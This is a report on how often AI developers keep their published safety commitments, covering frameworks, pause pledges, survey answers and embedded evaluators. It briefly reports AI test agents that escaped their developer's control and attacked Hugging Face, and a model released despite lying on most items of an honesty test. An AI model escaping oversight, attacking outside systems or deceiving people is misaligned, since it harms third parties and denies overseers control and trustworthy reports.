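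Nine of the 16 companies (56%) had published a full framework. The share rises to 63% if xAI's draft is counted, and to 75% if IBM's summary of its existing practices and Samsung's framework for on-device AI are also counted. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, so they had nothing left to do. Six of the other 13 companies (46%) published a full framework. The 46% figure is more relevant for predicting whether a company will do something new, although it comes from very few companies.

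Of the four companies that signed later, Magic had published a framework, while 01.AI, MiniMax and Nvidia had not. The UK government last added names to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, so it would be unfair to hold latecomers to the same deadline.

Some companies met the deadline without promising much. Meta published its framework about a week before the summit and limited some of its security measures to what was "commercially practicable". Google warned in its framework that it might not adopt its protocols unless other developers adopted similar ones. Even if both frameworks count as kept promises, they give little reason to expect either company to act on safety when doing so would hurt its business.

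xAI's draft contained even less. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes it as largely placeholders. Gallagher presents the findings of The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. The fuller version came out in August 2025, six months late.

### Promises by individual companies

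xAI's August framework also contained a rare numerical limit on releasing a model. If a model lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty, xAI would not deploy it. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it can act by itself, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under the limit at 49%.

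In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to "superalignment", its research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, over the next four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the superalignment team had never received that share. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. The four years don't end until July 2027, though, and a company could keep such a promise by providing most of the computing power in the final year. The promise included no yearly targets that outsiders could use to check progress.

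In the White House commitments, Google promised to publish reports on significant new models, including the results of safety tests. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model several weeks later. Google had called the March version experimental, so the report was late only if making an experimental version public counts as a release. British lawmakers later complained about both the report's timing and its contents.

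Developers did better on other promises. At the first AI safety summit, in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, the UK's AI Safety Institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024 and shared the results with its American counterpart. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the American institute access to major new models before and after release.

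In October 2026, OpenAI said it would announce details of outside safety assessors "in the coming weeks" (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*). OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Promise | Due | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Naver: publish a first safety framework | February 2025 | Kept | METR |
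| xAI: publish a safety framework | February 2025 | Draft first, full version six months late | Gallagher |
| Mistral and Zhipu: publish a safety framework | February 2025 | Not kept by mid-2026 | METR; Future of Life Institute |
| Anthropic: let the UK institute test a model before release | June 2024, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Kept for this model | FedScoop |
| OpenAI: 20% of computing power secured by July 2023 for superalignment | July 2027 | Team dissolved in May 2024, reportedly without its share | Fortune's unnamed sources |
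| Google: publish a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | On release, March 2025 | Several weeks later, contents disputed | Google's report; lawmakers' complaint |
| xAI: don't deploy a model that lies more than half the time on MASK | Any release after August 2025 | Released one at 71.9%, claiming an exemption | Gallagher |
| OpenAI: announce details of outside assessors | Within weeks of October 2026 | Kept on 16 November | CNBC; OpenAI |

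This table can't provide a reliable base rate, because journalists and watchdogs are more likely to write about broken promises than kept ones, and some of the kept promises are small. The promises that companies kept, such as publishing a framework or naming their assessors, didn't require them to give up much. To keep the promises they broke, OpenAI would have had to set aside computing power it could have used to build products, and xAI would have had to hold back a finished model.

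### Has legal force changed what companies do?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The companies still decide what the framework contains. A company that breaks its own rules can now face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which Gallagher considers too small to deter companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

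The first dispute came within weeks and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI classified as having high capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleges that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals that its developer didn't intend. In its safety report for the model, OpenAI said it was activating the safeguards associated with the classification, but it also acknowledged that the measures might not appear to meet the standard in its own framework.

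OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only if a model could also act independently over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. The company's admission lends some support to their reading. But even if OpenAI is right about what it meant, its safeguards depended on a finding it couldn't reliably make, so the commitment might never have come due.

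Google faced a similar complaint that month. Its framework calls for new safety evaluations when an update materially improves performance. An updated "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3 scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further evaluations before the launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which would mean that the earlier evaluations covered its predecessor.

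In all three disputes, the company said its rule didn't cover the model in question. xAI did so before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI and Google did so afterwards. Three cases are too few to show whether the law has made companies more careful, but they suggest that a forecaster should read the scope of each promise narrowly, as the company might when it wants to release a model.

The law may also have affected what companies are willing to promise. Anthropic had long had a detailed voluntary framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher finds the new document much thinner, with levels of risk but no binding measures attached to them, and expects that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against it. If so, legal force could raise the share of promises that companies keep by encouraging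 them to make easier ones. (Anthropic has since loosened its voluntary policy too, which is a revision rather than a failure to follow through.)

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI imposes similar duties on the companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the underlying AI Act is binding either way. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how enforcement affects what companies do. Signatories must also give their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office, but outsiders may not be able to see those frameworks in full. Regulators may therefore know that a company has kept its promise even when it appears from public records that it hasn't.

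### A lawsuit over safety claims

Older laws may matter more in the short run. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. California opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued OpenAI on 16 November.

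The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, yet missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

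Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarises a complaint alleging that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both counts cover the same period and define an incident the same way, OpenAI disclosed only about a third of the incidents. The subpoena shows how legal powers can help measure such a reporting gap.

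No court has yet ruled on the allegations. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified. It also said it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

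California wants a court to order changes at the company and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the state wins, a false voluntary statement about safety could cost a developer money, even if no AI law required the statement. Developers might then describe their practices more accurately or disclose less about them.

### The accord and the embedded evaluators

The Hugging Face attack also led to new promises that no one can enforce. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes their promised access as comparable to an employee's, letting them observe training, talk to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a matching pledge.

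On 29 September, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed an accord at the White House. They agreed, among other things, to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary and does not require companies to give the auditor or evaluator employee-like access.

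In September, Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty is an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic has acknowledged that standards for access, reporting and funding aren't settled, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits, which would use their own money.

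Publication soon became a point of dispute. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that trade secrets would leak to rivals.

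Anthropic answered that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major cuts. These terms are closer to the original pledges than strict editorial control would have been, but an evaluator new to Anthropic would have less freedom than Amodei had promised.

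OpenAI also dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators could learn less from staff than their formal access suggests.

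The four assessors that OpenAI named in November are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Apollo will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors can get unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and discussions with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will work on site for six weeks, reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

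This is much more access than outsiders usually get, but less than an employee has. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

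Whether OpenAI kept its word depends on which promise we mean. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds it plausible that the agreements satisfy the White House accord, which is how OpenAI presents them, but not that they satisfy Altman's earlier pledge, which OpenAI's announcement didn't mention. That seems right on the terms known so far. A forecaster who took Altman literally in September would have been wrong about the access, but it would also have been wrong to predict that OpenAI would do nothing.

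These promises led to visible action within about nine weeks, even though no one could enforce them. The attack, the state investigation and public alarm also put pressure on OpenAI during those weeks, so the action can't be attributed to the accord alone. The promise of outside scrutiny had no deadline, but in December the SI Force demanded that frontier developers hire external auditors by the end of the month, so anyone can check then whether the other signatories have done so.

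## What if a commitment is rewritten before it is tested?

A conditional commitment can go untested for years, and the developer can change its wording in the meantime.

When a model gets close to a danger threshold, it may be unclear whether the developer has to act on its commitment yet. Anthropic (2026) reported that some of its models had clearly approached thresholds in its safety framework, but it couldn't tell whether they had passed them. The models did well on most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't use those tests to show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. A developer that waited for proof could have delayed them for a long time without violating its commitment.

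A burdensome promise also gives a developer a reason not to find that the condition triggering it has been met. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe this as one of Anthropic's own arguments for changing its framework. The company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could have forced it to pause.

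### How much do safety frameworks change?

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on revisions. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Seven developers had published more than one version: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions, commitment by commitment.

A commitment here is any statement that the company will follow a practice, whether worded as strongly as "must" or as weakly as "may". A change counts as material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Replacing "we will" with "we aim to" is material, but renumbering a section isn't. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one way and weaker in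 another.

Zhu then checked each material change against the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. A change was *announced* if a reader of that account alone would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was *partially announced* if the account named the commitment or its group but not the direction or substance of the change, and *silent* otherwise. For example, Microsoft used to promise to discuss every six months how to improve its framework, and now promises to do so at least once every twelve months. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence", so the change was partially announced.

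xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The table covers the other eight, using Zhu's counts.

| Company's account of the change | All material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | New commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 140 (36%) | 57 (30%) | 26 (48%) | 57 (38%) |
| Partially announced | 134 (34%) | 69 (37%) | 12 (22%) | 53 (35%) |
| Silent | 118 (30%) | 61 (33%) | 16 (30%) | 41 (27%) |
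| Total | 392 | 187 | 54 | 151 |

Zhu reports that 64% of material changes are silent, but this includes changes that companies partially announced. Companies fully announced a smaller share of weakened commitments than of strengthened ones. They failed to mention the two kinds at all about equally often, so the difference is that they described weakened commitments more vaguely.

Across the twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Companies also added 173 commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. These counts can't show whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because a promise to halt a dangerous model counts the same as a promise to hold a meeting.

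In Zhu's counts, about 43% of the roughly 536 commitments in the earlier versions had been weakened, removed or moved by the next version. This rough base rate mostly reflects large revisions, because Zhu left out most of Anthropic's smaller ones. The one smaller revision that Zhu examined, as a check, changed only five of about 60 commitments.

The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. Language models made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, helped with the first coding and did all the independent checks. The models' codes matched Zhu's well on whether a change was material and which direction it went, but less well on whether the company had announced it. After rechecking disputed cases, Zhu lowered the share of completely silent changes from 53% to 30%, while the share of weakened commitments barely moved, from 77% to 75%. The finding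 about direction is therefore much more reliable than the one about silence. Zhu also didn't compare these rates with those in other industries, so it isn't known whether they are unusual.

### When "would" becomes "may"

Stelling and colleagues followed revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind, which both changed their frameworks while the researchers were scoring them. xAI changed "would" in the commitments of its February 2025 draft to "may" throughout the August version. The draft had committed xAI to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases, while the August text said only "we may notify". xAI also dropped a commitment to let outside experts test its safeguards.

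Google DeepMind loosened its wording too. In an earlier version of its safety framework, it said it "will" update its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, but in the September 2025 version it said they "may be updated if deemed necessary". The earlier threshold for AI that speeds up AI research included an example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, while the new one refers only to "historical rates". According to Zhu, Google DeepMind's announcement described its definitions as "sharpened".

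These edits make promises harder to break. A company that says it may notify the police keeps its word whether or not it does, so its follow-through rate could rise even as its behaviour gets worse. But Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may also simplify its public text while improving its internal practices. They argue that without changelogs and reasons for the changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a commitment has been adapted or weakened.

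Developers sometimes edit a commitment after a dispute. xAI kept its 50% limit on lying in the MASK test after releasing Grok Code Fast 1, which exceeded it. In June 2026 the company replaced the limit with a general requirement that risks be acceptable, so a later model would not break the rule by scoring above 50%. Zhu found no public explanation for the change.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

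Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with higher levels required for more capable models. If Anthropic became able to build models before it could provide the safeguards they required, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The company called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement prompted by the British government's interest in such policies.

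Anthropic softened the promise in October 2024. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the company would now "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. The company still promised to pause the training of comparable or stronger models if it lacked ASL-3 security. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

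The policy also had an exception that depended on what competitors did. According to Williams and Freund, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent measures.

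One part of the promise was tested in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for some models. On May 14, before activating them, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company said that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from people bypassing the safeguards on its public products. That may be right, but Anthropic still met a standard it had just made easier. To score the original promise, a forecaster would need to know whether the older standard would have delayed a release.

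Anthropic made the biggest change in February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The company kept its ASL-3 protections but made further delays depend on what its competitors were doing. The table compares its old and new promises for a model whose risks it can't adequately contain. The new promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

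| Situation | Policy before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Pause or delay | Delay for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Pause or delay | Delay until it matches their safety |
| A competitor with weak safety measures is level or ahead | Pause or delay, unless it uses the exception for competitors | No promise to delay |

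Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. The company said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It added that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that some higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It had considered defining those safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

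Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a "roadmap" of safety goals. The goals aren't binding, but the company said it would report its progress and try not to lower a goal just because it couldn't meet it. It has since revised the policy several times, and the contents list of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still includes the appendix on competitors.

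Anthropic explained the end of the pause commitment at length. But Zhu found 86 material changes in the same revision, 27 of which the company's account didn't mention even in general terms. One of those 27 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five other revisions, but not for this one.

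### Clauses that depend on competitors

OpenAI had added its own competitor clause in April 2025 and listed the change in its changelog. According to Zhu's summary, section 4.3 of the revised Preparedness Framework says the company may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capabilities without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards in response to such a release, it will be following its current framework, though the same act could count as a broken promise under the previous version.

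Google DeepMind has added a provision that lets it consider how much risk its model adds relative to competitors' models. Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", although it still promises not to deploy such a model without strong evidence that the mitigations work.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 Index said these three companies and Anthropic had retreated from pledges to pause unilaterally, and called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks generally. Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The revised texts support the finding that the four companies loosened their wording, but they don't show that any of them has since released a model it would previously have held back.

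These changes aren't independent. Stelling and colleagues point out that when companies measure their risk against competitors, one company's lower standard also lowers the standard for the rest. When four developers loosen their pledges, a forecaster therefore has less evidence than four independent decisions would provide.

### Learning from a bad promise, or escaping a good one?

Some revisions look like learning from experience. Anthropic first promised to assess its models every three months, then extended the interval to six because the shorter one had led its teams to run tests often instead of improving them. The company could hardly have known this before trying the shorter interval.

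The pause commitment is a harder case. Anthropic already knew about competition in 2023, since its first policy had an exception for reckless rivals. It later learned that governments were slower to act than it had hoped. But a promise to pause unilaterally matters most when nobody else is required to pause, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause in that situation.

Williams and Freund were critical of the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They argue that Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and relied on the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last, partly because relying on the exception would have tempted the company to understate the risk its models added. They had also thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause. If they were right, the new, weaker promise is a better guide to what the company will do.

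Three-quarters of the changes loosened promises, but that alone doesn't show whether companies were learning or avoiding constraints. A company that was only learning might also tighten some promises, but it would mostly loosen them if its first drafts were too strict. The timing is also ambiguous, because companies discover a rule's flaws when they are about to apply it, which is also when the rule becomes burdensome.

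Internal records would be more useful because they could show whether a change began with safety staff who had found that a test didn't work or with managers worried about a release date. Outsiders can check whether the company replaced the old promise with one that does the same job, and whether it restores the old promise once its stated reason for dropping it no longer applies. Such a check is possible for Anthropic, which has said it would delay a highly capable model if all its competitors with such models had strong safety measures and Anthropic didn't. If that happens and Anthropic rewrites the condition again, the better explanation will be that it wanted to escape the commitment.

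### How rewritten promises change the score

A forecaster has to decide how to count rewritten promises before calculating how often a company keeps its word. Suppose a company made ten promises, kept five, broke two, and rewrote three before they came due.

| How the three rewritten promises are counted | Follow-through rate |
|---|---|
| Left out | 5/7, or 71% |
| Counted as failures | 5/10, or 50% |
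| Counted as kept because the company met the new wording | 8/10, or 80% |

Leaving them out is reasonable only if the company would have kept the three at about the same rate as the other seven. That is doubtful because a company has more reason to rewrite a promise it expects to break. Among dropped corporate climate targets that researchers could check, most were on course to fail. Counting all three as failures may be too harsh if the company still did what it first promised. Under the last method, a company can improve its record by making its promises easier to keep.

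### Forecasting three outcomes over time

A forecaster can treat a rewrite as its own outcome rather than counting the promise as kept or broken. The forecaster then predicts separately whether the company will keep the promise, break it or rewrite it first. The promise stays open until one of these happens. Statisticians call these outcomes *competing risks* because whichever comes first rules out the others.

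We can estimate the rates from past cases by counting the promises open at the start of each year and calculating what share of them ended in each way during that year. This way, promises that are still open count for the years they have lasted, even though nobody knows how they will end.

Suppose a developer promises to withhold any model that crosses a danger threshold. Each year that the promise stays open, there is a 10% chance that a model crosses the threshold and a 20% chance that the developer rewrites the promise first. If the promise is tested, the developer keeps it 70% of the time. In the first year, the developer has a 7% chance of keeping the promise, a 3% chance of breaking it and a 20% chance of rewriting it, which leaves a 70% chance that the promise is still open. The same rates apply in each later year if the promise is still open.

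| By the end of | Kept | Broken | Rewritten | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 7% | 3% | 20% | 70% |
| Year 2 | 12% | 5% | 34% | 49% |
| Year 3 | 15% | 7% | 44% | 34% |

The most likely outcome is that the developer rewrites this promise before it is tested. A reader who knew only that the developer keeps 70% of its tested promises would miss this. The developer might still withhold the model once the promise is gone, so the forecaster also has to estimate how likely that is.

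Commitments may well be rewritten more often in practice than in this example. Of the eight revisions in Zhu's table of announcements, seven came between about seven and sixteen months after the previous version. If a threshold is two years away, a commitment could easily be revised twice first. At 43% per revision, it would have about a 32% chance (0.57 × 0.57) of getting through both revisions without being weakened, removed or moved. This estimate is crude because revisions vary in size and central promises may last longer than minor ones.

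The method also needs a rule for what counts as rewriting. If the new wording is at least as strict as the old, the original promise can stay open. If it is weaker, the forecaster records a rewrite with the date of the change and keeps checking the company's actions against the original wording.

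## Did the companies' survey answers match what they did next?

No published study appears to have compared AI developers' survey answers with their later conduct. Cumming (2025) announced the Winter 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index in a press release titled *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. Despite its title, the press release measures the companies against emerging global standards, which a company can fail to meet without breaking its own commitments. The cases below show how a forecast based on a survey answer would have been right or wrong. There are too few to give a success rate, and anyone choosing them today already knows how they ended.

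### Reading the published tables

The Future of Life Institute asked companies nearly the same questions in Summer 2025, Winter 2025 and Summer 2026. Only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai) answered the first survey (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Anthropic and Google DeepMind began answering in Winter 2025. In Summer 2026, Meta answered for the first time and xAI did not answer. A forecaster can compare answers across all three surveys only for OpenAI and Z.ai.

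The Future of Life Institute's 2026 table contains at least one error that would mislead a forecaster. The institute asked each company whether the released version of its latest model was the same one that went through the final safety tests. OpenAI answered yes in both 2025 editions. In the 2026 table, OpenAI's cell contains a no, with a comment about "3.1 Pro" and "FSF reports". Those are Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and its Frontier Safety Framework, and the same comment appears under Google DeepMind. OpenAI's real answer is missing, but anyone who copied the table would record a change in OpenAI's practice.

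The 2026 grading sheet also cites the company survey for Anthropic's statement that it takes a "nuanced rigorous approach" to safeguards on internal use. That statement is in the Winter 2025 table but not the 2026 one, so it may be an old answer carried forward.

A company's comment can also contradict the option it ticked. Google DeepMind ticked the option for companies that changed a model after testing and described every change in the model's documentation. But it commented that the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a short public report on the model, did not mention the changes, which it called very minor. It pointed to a fuller report on Gemini 3.0 Pro, which it considers its last new flagship. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the option for undescribed changes would have been more accurate. The comments are usually more informative than the ticks, and a forecaster who codes only the ticks will miss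 contradictions like this one.

### Z.ai's answers over one year

Z.ai's answers changed a lot between June 2025 and June 2026. The table shows five questions where they changed, with the answers as the Future of Life Institute printed them in its three editions. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

| Question | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
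|---|---|---|---|
| Status of safety framework | Published, implementation in progress | Published, implementation in progress | None published |
| Outside safety tests before releasing the latest model? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Testing required before broad internal use | Less strict than for public release | As strict as for public release | Less strict than for public release |
| Safeguards on internal use, out of five listed | 5 | 2 | 4 |
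| Plan for keeping AGI under control? | Yes, internal | Not yet, working on it | Yes, internal |

Outsiders can easily check only the first row, and its two 2025 answers were wrong. In the same Summer 2025 edition, the institute urged Z.ai to publish the framework it had promised in Seoul. Z.ai may have had an internal document in mind, but the form had an option for companies that had published nothing. A forecaster who believed the answer would have expected a framework to be well advanced by 2026.

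In the second row, Z.ai's yes in Summer 2025 referred to a plan, since it commented that "we intend to share our model with certain independent organizations". By winter it had apparently carried out the plan, and it named a tester, CAICT, a Chinese state research institute. But in 2026 it reported no outside tests of its latest model. Someone who forecast in June 2025 that Z.ai would use outside testers would have been right in November but wrong the following June.

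For the other three rows, we can't tell whether Z.ai changed its practices or just its answers. For example, it ticked live monitoring of suspicious outputs in Summer 2025 and again in 2026, but not in between. It seems more likely that different employees filled in the form, or that they read the question differently, than that Z.ai dropped such a system and rebuilt it within a year. In the terms of Morrison's model, the answers look unreliable, but they were given months apart, so we can't rule out real change.

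Z.ai was consistent on two other points. It said three times that it released the model version it had tested, and three times that a written policy required it to tell a regulator if a model exceeded its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. Z.ai has published no framework, so outsiders don't know where that threshold is. In 2026 it answered the whistleblowing section with "no changes since last year", although it had previously declined to answer that section.

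### xAI's two sets of answers

xAI's account of its whistleblowing policy changed almost as much within five months. In Summer 2025 it said that management had to approve an investigation before it could begin, and that the policy covered four kinds of concern, including pressure to compromise safety standards. In the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition, xAI said that investigators could act independently, but that the policy covered only violations of the law. It had listed five forms of retaliation that the policy explicitly banned, and now it listed none. The policy isn't public, so xAI could have rewritten it or merely described it differently.

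The evidence about xAI's safety framework is better. In Summer 2025, xAI said the framework was published and being implemented, though only a draft was public. By winter the full version was out, and xAI called it "substantially implemented". The next relevant release, Grok 4.1 Thinking, fit that answer because it met the framework's limit on lying. But xAI had already exempted a coding model from that limit, and it later dropped the limit altogether. Someone who trusted the winter answer would have been right about Grok 4.1 Thinking but wrong to expect the limit to last.

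### Plans that companies mentioned

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company doing what it said it planned to do. In Winter 2025 its whistleblowing policy was private, but it commented that "we expect to share more publicly in the near future". In its 2026 answer it linked to a public policy for reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had updated in February. Anyone can open the document, so readers don't have to take Anthropic's word that it is public. Its broader whistleblowing policy, which covers violations of law and of other company rules, remains internal, but Anthropic had said only that it expected to "share more", and it did.

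Google DeepMind made a similar promise in the winter, saying it planned to "set out more detail on our external testing programme in future". Its 2026 answer leaves out that sentence. In reply to a new question on the subject, the company said that it pays testers and described how it checks their independence. It is unclear whether this fulfils the plan, because the company gave no date and did not list the details it would publish.

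OpenAI extended its whistleblowing policy to more people, though it had not announced a plan to do so in the survey. In both 2025 editions of the survey, it said the policy protected current employees and contractors from retaliation. In 2026 it added research partners, suppliers and people who help a whistleblower, but not former employees.

Deadlines are rare in these answers. OpenAI's 2026 response mentions one for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to the company. In March 2026 the foundation committed to invest at least $1 billion within 12 months, with AI resilience as a core focus. This will be fairly easy to check in March 2027, but the commitment covers the foundation's spending, not how the company handles its models.

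### What "implemented" meant in 2026

The institute asked companies how far they had put their frameworks into practice. "Substantially implemented" meant that most of the policies, processes and safeguards were operational, and "fully implemented" meant that all of them were.

| Company | Answer in 2026 | Grade for its framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Substantially implemented | B− |
| OpenAI | Implementation in progress | C+ |
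| Google DeepMind | Fully implemented | C |
| Meta | Substantially implemented | C− |

Google DeepMind reported the most complete implementation, but the institute's reviewers gave its framework a lower grade than OpenAI's. These measures can differ because a company can fully implement a framework that requires little, and may need years to implement a demanding one. Forecasting a company's conduct requires knowing both how demanding its framework is and how much of it is in place.

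Google DeepMind also qualified its answer, saying it had implemented everything "required by the policy and the risks we have detected". The company could therefore lack safeguards for risks it had not detected. It was also describing a version of the framework dated 17 April 2026, three days before the institute sent out the survey, so there had been little time to see that version in operation.

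OpenAI answered "in progress" in all three editions about a framework it had last updated in April 2025. In the winter edition it reported introducing safeguards against high biological and chemical risk, starting with a product launched that July, but it gave no such detail in 2026. Anthropic also repeated its winter answer in 2026, but it had replaced its framework in between and dropped the old promise to pause, so the same answer now referred to different promises.

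Companies that chose "substantially implemented" were supposed to say which parts were missing and when they expected to finish. Anthropic and xAI chose that option in the winter, and Anthropic and Meta chose it in 2026. The published table doesn't list missing parts or a completion date for any of these four answers, so forecasters have no plans to check from the question most likely to produce them.

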